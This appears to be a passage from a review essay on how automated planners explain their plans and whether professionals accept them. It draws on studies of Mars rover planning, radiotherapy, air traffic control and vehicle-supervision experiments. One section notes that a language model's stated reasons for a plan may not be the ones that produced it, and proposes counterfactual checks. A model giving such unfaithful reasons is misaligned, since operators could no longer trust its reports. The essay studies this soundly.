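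Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on people in a 2019 follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. First, 22 participants played the robot in a search-and-rescue task and explained twelve routes by correcting a teammate's map. The twelve participants who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The ten who were asked to be brief mostly marked the smallest set of differences that would explain the route. The researchers had shown everyone how to mark corrections, so the experiment does not show whether people would explain routes this way unprompted. Some participants also added notes comparing the route's cost with that of other routes.

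Another 27 people then played the commander outside the building. They saw a route and a map that might be out of date, and had to judge whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Most participants who asked for an explanation went on to judge correctly, but the study had no comparison group without access to explanations, so it is hard to say how much they helped. The researchers also warned participants of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route but never showed them such a route, so the study could not test whether explanations help people catch one.

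The participants did not always ask for an explanation when the theory predicts they would. When the route was worse than another on their own map, they did not ask for one about 40% of the time. When the route was the best on their map, they asked about a third of the time. The researchers attributed the missing requests mostly to the limits of human reasoning, since people did not work out that a better route seemed to exist. An operator who misses this will not think to ask, so a system that explains only on request will leave some false beliefs in place.

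### Finding out what would have to go

MAPGEN's operators wanted to know what they would have to give up to let the rover drive further. Plan-property dependencies answer this kind of question. The user starts with a list of properties that a plan might have, such as "the shopping gets done" or "grandma gets home". Before the user asks any questions, the software finds every minimal conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of properties that no single plan can satisfy, although some plan can satisfy the rest if any one property is dropped.

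Suppose a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match clashes with dinner. The only minimal conflict is {dinner, match}. The current plan includes the shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it doesn't include dinner. The software looks for conflicts between dinner and things already in the plan, and finds {dinner, match}. It removes dinner from this conflict, which leaves the match, and answers that the parent would have to give up the match to cook dinner.

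Unlike MAPGEN's conflicts, these are between things that users asked for and can recognise.

*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues) tested the method on three tasks: delivering parcels with limited fuel, running a family's afternoon, and collecting data with a Mars rover. Each task had 40 online participants, and half of them could ask why a plan lacked a property. Each property was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for finding plans with high totals. Neither the planner nor the explanations took the points into account, so participants had to find the best trade-offs themselves.

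The explanations helped most in the task about the family's afternoon. In the parcel task, the group with explanations had a smaller lead, which appeared after about 12 minutes. In the rover task, the lead lasted only for about the first 21 minutes. This lead was larger among people who had used the same software on an earlier task, so some of the difficulty may have come from learning the tool.

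The way Eifler and colleagues excluded participants probably makes the method look better than it is. Of the 50 people who had access to explanations, they excluded 11 who never asked a question. They excluded only two of the 36 people in the other group, for not completing the task properly. The group with explanations therefore included only people willing to use them, who may also have been more persistent planners.

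Participants who received no explanations described what they would have liked to ask. Thirteen wanted to know more about the rules, such as whether they could leave a guitar at the music lesson. One asked why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. Dependencies would show that person which goals clash with the shopping trip, but not why.

### Leaving out detail

Software can look for the cause of a difference between two plans by simplifying the problem, a method called abstraction. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks why a delivery plan uses Truck 1 instead of Truck 2. The planner makes a second plan that uses Truck 2 and takes longer. The software then removes constraints from the problem until both trucks do equally well. If removing the weight limit on a bridge has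 this effect, the weight limit explains the difference.

Removing too much from the problem would also make the plans equal. Suppose the delivery takes 30 minutes with Truck 1 and 50 with Truck 2. Without the weight limit, both take 30. If driving took no time, both might take 5, but that would explain little. Krarup and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Convergence* is the share of the difference that disappears. *Perturbation* is, here, the change in the original plan's delivery time, divided by that time. Removing the weight limit gives a convergence of 1 − 0/20 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/30 = 0. Ignoring driving time also gives a convergence of 1, but a perturbation of 25/30, or about 0.83. The best explanations have high convergence and low perturbation.

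To see whether people explain plans in this way, Krarup and colleagues gave 20 participants four planning tasks and asked two questions about each. Participants had to say why an extra constraint made the plan worse or made the task impossible. Of their 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. The researchers could match 151 of the 160 (94%) to abstractions, but they counted almost any feature of the task that a participant blamed as something one could abstract away, which makes the figure less impressive.

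People often blamed the wrong thing. Of the 265 abstractions in their explanations, 159 fully removed the difference between the plans and 48 had no effect on it. In a task about a satellite, participants blamed the difference 21 times on the time needed to switch on, calibrate or switch off a second instrument. The satellite could do these things while doing something else, so they did not delay the plan. Krarup and colleagues want software to give explanations like the ones people give. Since people evidently don't test whether each supposed cause makes a difference, that seems sensible only if the software keeps doing so.

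A planner can simplify its explanation, without simplifying the problem, by naming the subgoal that an action serves. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022), people ran a restaurant kitchen in a game while software recommended each action. Some saw only the action, such as "chop the tomato". Others also saw its possible immediate uses, such as a salad, a pasta dish or a burger. A third group saw the action and only the meal it was meant for in the plan, as in "chop the tomato for the salad meal".

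The study had 105 participants in seven groups of 15. Three groups received good advice throughout, three received advice that was right about 85% of the time, and one received none. With the unreliable advice, people followed good recommendations about equally often in all three versions. People who saw the subgoals avoided more of the bad recommendations in both games that measured this, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. In a final game without advice, both groups that had seen subgoals delivered their meals with significantly less delay than people who had received unreliable advice with no explanation, so they seem to have learned something about the task itself.

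The test suited this kind of explanation unusually well because Das and colleagues created the bad advice by replacing the right action with one for a later meal, and the subgoal showed which meal the action was for. A player who read "for the pasta meal" when the salad was due had good reason to be suspicious. If the advice had been to cook the right dish for too long, the subgoal would have looked normal. Simplified explanations help people find faults in the details they include, but a fault can just as easily be in a detail left out.

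### What the planner does not know

Model reconciliation requires information about what the operator believes in order to choose which facts to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the software already had this information, and in 2019 they chose search and rescue as their setting partly because such teams start with a shared floor plan of the building. The information may be much harder to obtain in other settings. For example, Brandão and colleagues doubt that a robot can easily tell which obstacles its user has overlooked.

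If the software has the operator's beliefs wrong, its explanation may be true and still not address the operator's objection. Suppose the rescue operator already knows that the rubble has gone, but objects to the north route because the ceiling there is unstable. Software designed to correct an operator's old map would only explain that the corridor is clear. Contrastive explanations and dependencies avoid this particular mistake because they start from the operator's own question or wishes.

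All these methods have a more serious weakness. They draw on the planner's own model, so they can't reveal facts that the model lacks. Suppose the model contains nothing about the ceiling. The planner can correctly show that north scores better than east by its own criteria, and identify the clear corridor as the reason, but an operator can't learn from either explanation whether the ceiling will hold.

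Model reconciliation could make things worse. As Chakraborti and colleagues define it, every correction must bring the human's model closer to the planner's. If the software had a record of the operator's belief that the ceiling was unstable, but its own model contained no such hazard, it would treat the belief as an error. The shortest explanation of the north route might then be that the ceiling is fine. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to argue back and get the robot's model changed, but their method does not determine when the person is right. With a contrastive question, the operator can at least act on what they know by asking for a plan that avoids the north corridor. These methods cannot settle whether operators would hold on to a correct objection when given a convincing explanation.

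### Plans written by language models

Language models can help with explanations without doing any planning. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used one to translate between ordinary English and software that computes plan-property dependencies. They asked 131 online participants to plan a family's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. About half chose from a fixed set of questions and got answers in standard wording. The others could type their own questions or pick from the language model's suggestions.

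The groups scored an average of 20.5 and 20.8 points out of 27. The difference was not significant, but the group with the language model found its explanations more helpful. The model correctly interpreted 91 questions in a sample of 100. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether it summarised the answers correctly. A mistake in a summary would be hard for a user to notice, because it would read as smoothly as a correct one.

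When a language model writes a plan and gives reasons for it, the reasons are also generated text and may not be the ones that led to the plan. None of the user studies above tested this, because their plans came from conventional planning software, programmed agents or the researchers.

Suppose a language model sends the rescue robot north and gives the cleared rubble as its reason. The operator can check with a camera whether the corridor is clear. To find out whether that influenced the plan, someone has to put the rubble back into the description of the building and ask for a new plan, preferably several times, because the model's answers may vary. If the model keeps choosing north, the cleared rubble probably didn't determine the route.

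An operator may have enough reason to approve today's route if it is short and the corridor is clear. But if the operator believes the stated reason, they will also expect the model to avoid the north corridor the next time rubble blocks it.

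## Do professionals reject plans they do not understand?

If operators refuse plans they do not understand, a planner without good explanations is useless to them, however good its plans are. The Mars missions are a poor test of whether operators do this, because so much else changed between MAPGEN and the Onboard Planner. Studies of stock allocators, doctors and air traffic controllers are better tests, because the researchers could hold more of the circumstances constant. None found that professionals simply reject what they do not understand. At a fashion company, staff followed advice more often when they could not interpret it than when they could.

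### Stock allocation at a fashion company

At Tapestry, the New York company behind Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. In the working paper *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two models that recommended quantities to these allocators. The models performed about equally well, but allocators could interpret only one.

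In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches, Brown describes the two models that advised the allocators. The interpretable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For example, if a store sold 10, 12 and then 20 handbags, and the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.6, and the model would recommend about 16. An allocator could check this on paper. The other model used machine learning to find patterns in sixteen weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays, and followed no simple rule that an allocator could check. Each model advised on half of the allocators' decisions, and both gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

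The allocators accepted more of the advice from the model they could not interpret than from the interpretable one. When they used the interpretable model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less. Brown does not say how large these differences were. DeStefano and colleagues limit the finding to conditions in which the allocators felt very uncertain, as people often do when predicting what a shop will sell.

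To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They concluded that the allocators were prone to *overconfident troubleshooting*, which means rejecting an interpretable algorithm's advice in the mistaken belief that one understands the processes behind it. In the handbag example, an allocator who sees that the 16 comes mostly from last week's 20 might decide that a party of tourists bought the extra bags, and send 11. Such explanations could be true, but they were wrong often enough to make the allocators' results worse. The machine-learning model gave the allocators much less information on which to base such explanations.

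The allocators with the simple model knew how it worked, but they could not tell from that when it would fail. Understanding the arithmetic seems to have made them overconfident about demand.

The two models also differed in who had worked on them. The allocators knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this *social proofing*, in which people who are unsure what to do take guidance from respected peers with similar knowledge and experience. According to Brown, the researchers attributed the higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model that allocators could not interrogate. The experiment cannot show the effect of either factor alone. That would require an interpretable model that peers had tested and an uninterpretable one that they had not.

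The allocators may have had a more ordinary reason to overrule the simple model. Someone who knows that it uses only the last three weeks' sales can fairly object to it just before a holiday, but has no such objection to a model they know includes holidays. Although the two models performed similarly overall, the allocators may have judged them partly by their inputs.

The experiment is better evidence against the acceptance claim than for the idea that interpretability puts people off. Skilled staff who had some knowledge of the business and were free to choose regularly acted on advice they could not interpret. It is much less certain whether they would have done so without their colleagues' involvement.

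### Radiotherapy plans

Before a course of radiotherapy, a clinic chooses the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams so that the tumour gets the prescribed dose and surrounding organs get as little as possible. A specialist usually prepares the plan on a computer, and a radiation oncologist approves it. The oncologist can judge the plan by the doses it would deliver, whether a person or software produced it.

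UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a release from the hospital network that includes the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, describes software that McIntosh, Purdie and colleagues at the centre developed to make treatment plans for prostate cancer. The software compares a new patient's scans with those of 99 earlier patients, finds the most similar ones and infers a treatment from theirs. Oncologists compared the software's plan with a human one for each of 100 patients, without knowing which was which. They judged 89% of the software's plans acceptable and preferred the software's plan for 72% of the patients. The software cut the time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47.

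The oncologists chose the software's plan for 83% of the first 50 patients, who had already had their treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. They chose it for 61% of the other 50, who were about to start treatment and would receive whichever plan the oncologist chose. Hospital Healthcare Europe, a trade publication, reports that the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and that the researchers could not fully explain it.

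The obvious difference between the two halves of the study was that in the second, a real patient would receive the treatment. The patients were also different people, though similar in age and illness. The oncologists did not know which plans came from the software, so the fall is unlikely to reflect a dislike of machines, unless they had learned to recognise its work. A lack of understanding doesn't explain the fall either, because they knew just as little about each plan's origin in both halves.

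In Borfitz's *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (2021), Purdie says that when the two plans were of similar quality, the physicians seemed to go back to the one more like the treatments they had used before. This makes sense if, for example, one plan spares slightly more of the bladder and the other slightly more of the rectum. An oncologist may find the unfamiliar plan a little better on paper, but when treating a patient, may prefer the treatment whose side effects they have seen in many other patients. However, this explanation is Purdie's impression, and the study did not test it. He and McIntosh also receive royalties connected with the technology, as UHN discloses.

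Even with real patients, the oncologists chose the software's plan more often than not, and the centre went on to use such plans for most of its prostate patients. The software took about six months to develop, but getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years, during which the team introduced it in steps, consulted the oncologists and showed them how well it performed. Purdie also credits presenting the results to physicians in a familiar form, inside their usual planning program. He advises hospitals to choose an algorithm that physicians can understand and trust, but the measures he and his colleagues describe taking mostly concerned evidence, habit and convenience.

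Other clinics have found similarly high rates of approval. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three doctors reviewed two plans for each of 20 patients. They would have approved the automated plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the human plan in 55. In routine treatment of rectal cancer, Zhai, in *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, found that about 81% of automated plans met clinical standards with no human changes. One hospital has used automated planning long enough to report on 1,000 consecutive patients with head and neck cancer. Before that, according to *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, its physicians had preferred the automated plans in most comparisons. (VMAT is a form of radiotherapy in which the machine rotates around the patient.)

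Doctors who agree that a plan is acceptable may still disagree about whether they prefer it. *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* reports that oncologists found 90–95% of the software's plans acceptable. Two of the four oncologists almost never preferred them to the human plans, while the other two often did. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared plans in 16 cases. Both considered every automated plan fit for use, but one preferred the automated plan in ten cases and the other in six.

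The oncologists seem to disagree about what makes a plan good. Differences in understanding do not easily explain their disagreement, since those in each study were looking at the same plans. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* notes that treatment planning has no well-defined optimal solution. Doctors also disagree when they are not asked to choose between human and machine. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, oncologists and physicists in a single department gave the same plans substantially different ratings. The automatically generated plans received the highest typical scores and caused the least disagreement.

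Staff may also change plans that are already good enough. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* describes a clinic where planners adjusted the software's plans by hand before use, and all 78 of the adjusted plans were acceptable. The adjustments helped more patients meet every clinical goal and lowered the estimated risk of complications, but the average reduction in risk was too small to matter much to patients. A study that counted adjusted plans as rejected would record many rejections at this clinic, even though its planners used the software every day.

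### Advice that matches the controller's own

If professionals prefer plans that resemble their own, software might gain their acceptance by imitating how they plan. Air traffic control researchers use the term *strategic conformance* for how closely an automated solution matches the way the operator would solve the problem. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* defines this match as covering both the solution and the reasoning behind it.

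In the MUFASA project, sixteen air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator and later received advice on similar-looking traffic. Some of this advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, disguised so that the controller would not recognise it. Controllers accepted the replayed advice more often than advice that differed from their own solutions, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. They still rejected it in about a quarter of cases.

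Failure to understand the method is an unlikely cause of those rejections, because the method was the controllers' own. One likely reason is that people do not always solve the same problem the same way. A controller who turned the left-hand aircraft in the first session may want to turn the right-hand one in the second, and will then disagree with an exact copy of the earlier decision. Controllers may also have judged the advice more harshly because they thought it came from a machine. The figure of a quarter does not distinguish between these two explanations.

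MAHALO, a later European project, varied both the advice and the information that came with it. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe its two simulations, one in Italy and one in Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They report 34 controllers and analyse the results of 32, but *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* reports 36, with 20 in the first simulation and 16 in the second.

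Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six traffic situations six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that detected conflicts and recommended turning one of the aircraft. The recommendations came in three versions.

- Personalised advice followed the habits that the controller had shown in the first session.
- Group advice came from a model trained on the solutions of many controllers.
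- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' habits, and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line marking the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest also included a short text that explained the solution and gave the distance at which the aircraft should pass each other. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two situations, one with the aircraft crossing at 68° and one at 134°. Controllers could accept or alter the advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

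The type of advice made a difference, but the best type varied from one simulation to another.

| Simulation | Crossing angle | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Advice that they agreed with least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimised | Personalised and group |
| Italy | 134° | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68° | Personalised and optimised | Group |
| Sweden | 134° | Personalised and group | Optimised |

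Westin and colleagues attribute some of this to the advice itself. The personalised advice was based on only six examples of each situation, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a gap of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and aimed for more than 10. In the 68° situation, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own approach than the advice supposedly modelled on them. So the Italian result may also show people agreeing with advice that resembled their own method, even though the condition labels suggest the opposite.

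Transparency had no significant overall effect. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they had more information. To find out why, Westin and colleagues split the controllers by whether the gap they usually left was nearer to or further from the gap the optimised advice aimed for. With more information, the nearer group generally responded as well as before or better, while the further group tended to respond worse. In the Italian 134° situation with the full explanation, the typical controller in the nearer group left the gap unchanged, and the typical controller in the further group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

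The comparison is rough, because each group had only seven or nine people and the researchers made many comparisons, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a controller likes to keep aircraft 12 miles apart and the software recommends a turn that leaves 7. The controller may not notice the difference from a line on the screen, but sees it in a text that gives the figure and changes the heading. A colleague who is happy with 7 miles reads the same text and accepts the advice. Understanding a plan better can therefore give some people a reason to reject it, which the acceptance claim leaves out.

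MAHALO provides less evidence about advice that operators find baffling. A conflict between two aircraft is a familiar problem, and controllers in Sweden mostly rated their own understanding highly even when they saw only the line. For personalised advice at the lowest level of transparency, the middle half of the ratings were all 5 or 6 out of 6, which left little room for an explanation to help. Understanding seemed to drop only for advice that the controllers also agreed with less, which was group advice in one situation and optimised advice in the other. They may have called a solution hard to understand partly because they would not have chosen it.

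Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw guidelines from the same project and conclude that personalised advice with little transparency offered the greatest benefits. They write that as long as the system does the right thing, "transparency is not required." The results are too uneven to support this, since controllers clearly preferred the optimised advice to the personalised advice in one of the four situations. The principle is also useful only if someone already knows that the advice is right, and finding that out is the controller's job. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend, more cautiously, that software explain itself mainly when its solution differs from the one the operator would choose, which is easier to defend. They warn that imitating each controller could make traffic control as a whole less efficient.

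According to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the controllers were open to using the system but less keen to act on its output without inspecting it first. Wanting to inspect the output is different from wanting to know how the system works. A controller can inspect a recommended turn by checking where the aircraft will pass, much as the Mars rover drivers checked Claude's route against the terrain.

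### Experience, colleagues and labels

Studies of other jobs suggest that people compare advice with their own experience and with what their colleagues do. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of new research in the journal *Management Science*, describes a study by Liu and colleagues of drivers on a ride-sharing platform that had begun to recommend where they should wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it contradicted their own past experience of a place and time, or when other drivers were doing something different. Neither factor has much to do with how well the drivers understood the algorithm.

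People may be more willing to follow a plan when they have contributed to it. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow it, but became more willing once it took their sales forecasts into account. They may have valued having a say, the advice may have moved closer to what they already thought, or their forecasts may have improved the advice.

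San Francisco's school district needed new school start times, which affect bus costs and family routines, and every option was bound to upset someone. The *Management Science* survey describes how Lian and colleagues gave officials tools for exploring thousands of near-optimal schedules instead of a single finished one. The district adopted a schedule that saves $5 million a year. Like the Mars operators who built MAPGEN's plans in small pieces, the officials could see what each choice involved without studying the search procedure. But no second district received only a finished schedule for comparison, so it is unclear how much the tools mattered.

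People's beliefs about the source of advice can change how much they use it. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described in the same survey, participants estimated Airbnb rental prices. They relied more on an algorithm when the researchers said it incorporated human expertise, especially if they earned a fixed amount regardless of accuracy. This fits the Tapestry interviews, where knowing that colleagues had worked on the model seems to have reassured people. Beliefs about the source cannot explain the Toronto result, because the plans there had no labels.

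Higher stakes can either increase or reduce people's reliance on an algorithm. Greiner and colleagues found that participants relied more on the algorithm when their pay depended on their performance. In Toronto, the oncologists chose the software's plans less often when a patient's treatment depended on the choice. Greiner's participants were pricing strangers' flats and had only their own guesses as an alternative, whereas the oncologists had another finished plan from a trained specialist. When more is at stake, people may choose whichever option seems safer, and in a clinic that is often the familiar one.

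The best evidence here that making information easier to interpret can raise acceptance comes from the Spanish clothing retailer Zara. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how closely Zara's managers followed software that recommended clearance prices. Most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check, according to IESE, the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works. Zara later gave managers feedback on their revenue in a form that was easier to interpret. They then followed the software more, and those who had overruled it most changed the most.

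However, the managers came to understand how their own decisions had turned out, which is closer to learning when the planner fails, and when they themselves fail, than to learning how the software sets a price. Dargnies and colleagues found something similar in an online hiring experiment with 754 managers, also in the *Management Science* survey. When managers received feedback on their own hiring performance, the share who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. Overconfidence had made them less willing to delegate. If the same is true of allocators, showing them how often their handbag stories were wrong might help more than hiding the weighted average.

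### Why following a plan does not show good judgement

The Tapestry allocators did better when they accepted more advice, but only because the advice was usually better than their corrections. In other businesses, human corrections add value. In a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues found that profits rose by an average of 4.92% when staff could adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Their changes helped most with high-margin products, products with little sales history and those from large suppliers. An algorithm has little data on a new product, so it makes sense that people could improve on it. At that company, accepting more of the forecasts unchanged would have lowered profits.

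Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with people who evaluated loan applications alongside an algorithm. The *Management Science* survey reports that the two together did better than either alone, and that this required disagreement, because evaluators who always agreed with the algorithm would only have matched its results. The gains were larger when evaluators noticed signs of contradiction in the algorithm's output and used them to override bad recommendations.

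Professional review may also leave the software's errors in place. Before radiotherapy, software now often draws a first outline of the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, which physicians then correct. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, compared algorithms that did this for patients with bladder cancer. The outlines that began with the worse algorithm were still worse after physicians had reviewed and adjusted them, so the physicians' approval was a poor guarantee of quality.

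Clinicians can have a good reason to leave an automated outline unchanged. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* found that clinicians tended to accept the software's outlines or change them very little, and gives two possible reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine without enough scrutiny. The other is that experienced clinicians may notice a small error and decide that it is not worth the time to fix. Either would produce the same record of accepted outlines, but the study lends the second some support, because the doses were clinically equivalent when planners recalculated the treatment for each set of outlines.

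The Toronto oncologists rejected 11% of the software's plans as unacceptable. This figure doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones, so testing that would require a trial that included plans with known faults. The Tapestry experiment lacked such a test too. Its allocators had a good model that they could not interpret, and they did well to follow it. If a data error had made the model send a hundred winter coats to a shop in Miami, they might have caught it at once, but a plan to send thirty coats to a shop that needed fifteen would have been much harder to catch.

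## Does showing operators the reasons for a plan improve their decisions?

Unlike the Tapestry and Toronto studies, laboratory studies of supervisory control, in which one person oversees automated vehicles or acts on automated advice, often include deliberately faulty plans. The researchers vary how much of the planner's reasoning people can see, then count how many good plans they accept and how many bad ones they reject. In most of these experiments, people who saw more of the reasoning accepted more good plans, but they usually rejected no more of the bad ones.

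### The three levels of transparency

Many of these studies decide what to display using the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the example of a military pilot who notices three enemy aircraft, works out from their positions what they are trying to do, and predicts whether they will attack. The SAT model sets out what an automated system should show people to support each of these steps.

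| Level | What the display shows | Example from the rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, current state and proposed actions | The robot will take the north corridor to the survivor |
| 2 | Reasoning, including the constraints considered | The north corridor is clear and costs 6, while east costs 10 |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | The robot has a 90% chance of getting through |

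Level 1 covers what the plan will do, and Level 2 roughly covers why the planner chose it. Level 3 can also include the system's past errors, which would help an operator learn when the system fails.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the transparency levels as independent, so a display could show the predicted outcome without the reasoning. Bhaskara notes that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. But researchers normally add each level to the ones below it, so when people do better at Level 3, which adds the prediction, it is hard to say whether the prediction helped by itself or only in combination with the reasoning.

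### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software offered two plans and recommended one. Participants had eight missions at each level of transparency, and the recommendation was wrong on three of each eight.

According to Bhaskara, participants accepted about 76% of the good recommendations when they saw only the basic plan, 87% when they also saw the reasoning, and 89% when they saw information about uncertainty as well. The last increase was not significant. Each person saw only five good recommendations at each level of information, so the reasoning led to roughly one more correct acceptance for every two people. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add that participants were best at both accepting good plans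 and rejecting bad ones when they had the most information, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display, people again did best with the most information but took longer to decide.

A group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of larger experiments on a similar task. One of these, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), gave 193 people, many of them students, 120 missions each. Each mission showed a map with two uncrewed vehicles and an area to search. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, ease of detection and fuel use, and lower scores were better. Percentages showed how much each score mattered for that mission. Hazards such as storms changed a vehicle's scores if they lay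 on its path. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and participants had a minute to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

Suppose arrival time counts for 80% of the decision. The ground vehicle needs 30 minutes. The aircraft needs 24, plus 14 for a storm on its path. That makes 38, so the ground vehicle is better. The Recommender adds only 4 minutes for the storm, gets 28 and proposes the aircraft. All participants can see on the map that the storm adds 14 minutes. Half of them see only the Recommender's final score of 28, and have to add 24 and 14 themselves to discover the mistake. The other half also see a storm symbol with "+4" beside it, which they can compare directly with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender had left out the storm, the symbol would be missing.

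Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, because it sometimes made a mistake but still proposed the right vehicle. For example, if it had added 10 minutes for the storm, it would have given the aircraft a score of 34 and correctly proposed the ground vehicle. This kept participants from rejecting the plan whenever they spotted an error.

| Measure | Final scores only | Calculation also shown |
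|---|---|---|
| Good plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Bad plan rejected, when advice was 90% reliable | 67% | 65% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The Recommender was reliable on 90% of missions for half of the participants and on 65% for the other half. Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the less reliable advice did worse on the good plans. People who saw the calculation did about equally well at both levels of reliability. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the calculation prevented underreliance on the less reliable advice. That is probably right, but someone who chose the right vehicle and misjudged the information scored nothing, so part of the improvement may have been in judging the information rather than in choosing vehicles.

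The calculation did much less to prevent overreliance. Participants who could see it rejected 76% of the bad plans when the advice was often wrong, but only 65% when it was usually right. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people who expected good advice checked it less carefully, though they did not record where participants looked. This evidence is fairly weak by itself because the more general statistical test did not show that reliability affected how many bad plans people rejected, and each person with the more reliable advice saw at most twelve bad plans.

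### More accurate and more inclined to agree

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with advice that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display showed little more than how the Recommender weighted the three scores. In the other half, it also showed the full calculation. When participants saw the calculation, they accepted more good plans, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the Recommender more. They rejected the same share of bad plans with or without it.

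The participants became better at telling good plans from bad ones and also more inclined to agree with the software, which may sound contradictory. The researchers measure the two separately. Let H be the share of good plans that a person accepts, and F the share of bad plans that the person accepts. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and a lower c means that they are more inclined to accept whatever the software proposes.

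Suppose a fuller display raises H, the share of good plans accepted, from 88% to 94%, while F, the share of bad plans accepted, stays at 33%. Then d′ rises from about 1.6 to 2.0, and c falls from about −0.37 to −0.56. Measured by d′, the operator has become better at telling good plans from bad. But if the planner gets 90 plans in 100 right, the operator would accept about five more good plans and still carry out about three of the ten bad ones, so the display would help very little where bad plans are the main danger.

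Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled the results of six experiments on this task. On average, people with fuller displays accepted more of the good plans, were better at telling good plans from bad, and decided faster. They also trusted the automation more and had a lower workload. However, fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the automation, and did not significantly increase the share of bad plans they rejected. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people with more information rejected fewer bad plans and were worse overall at telling good plans from bad.

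The performance claim is about half right for this task. People who see less of the reasoning do make worse use of plans, but mainly because they reject good plans.

### When people can choose what to see

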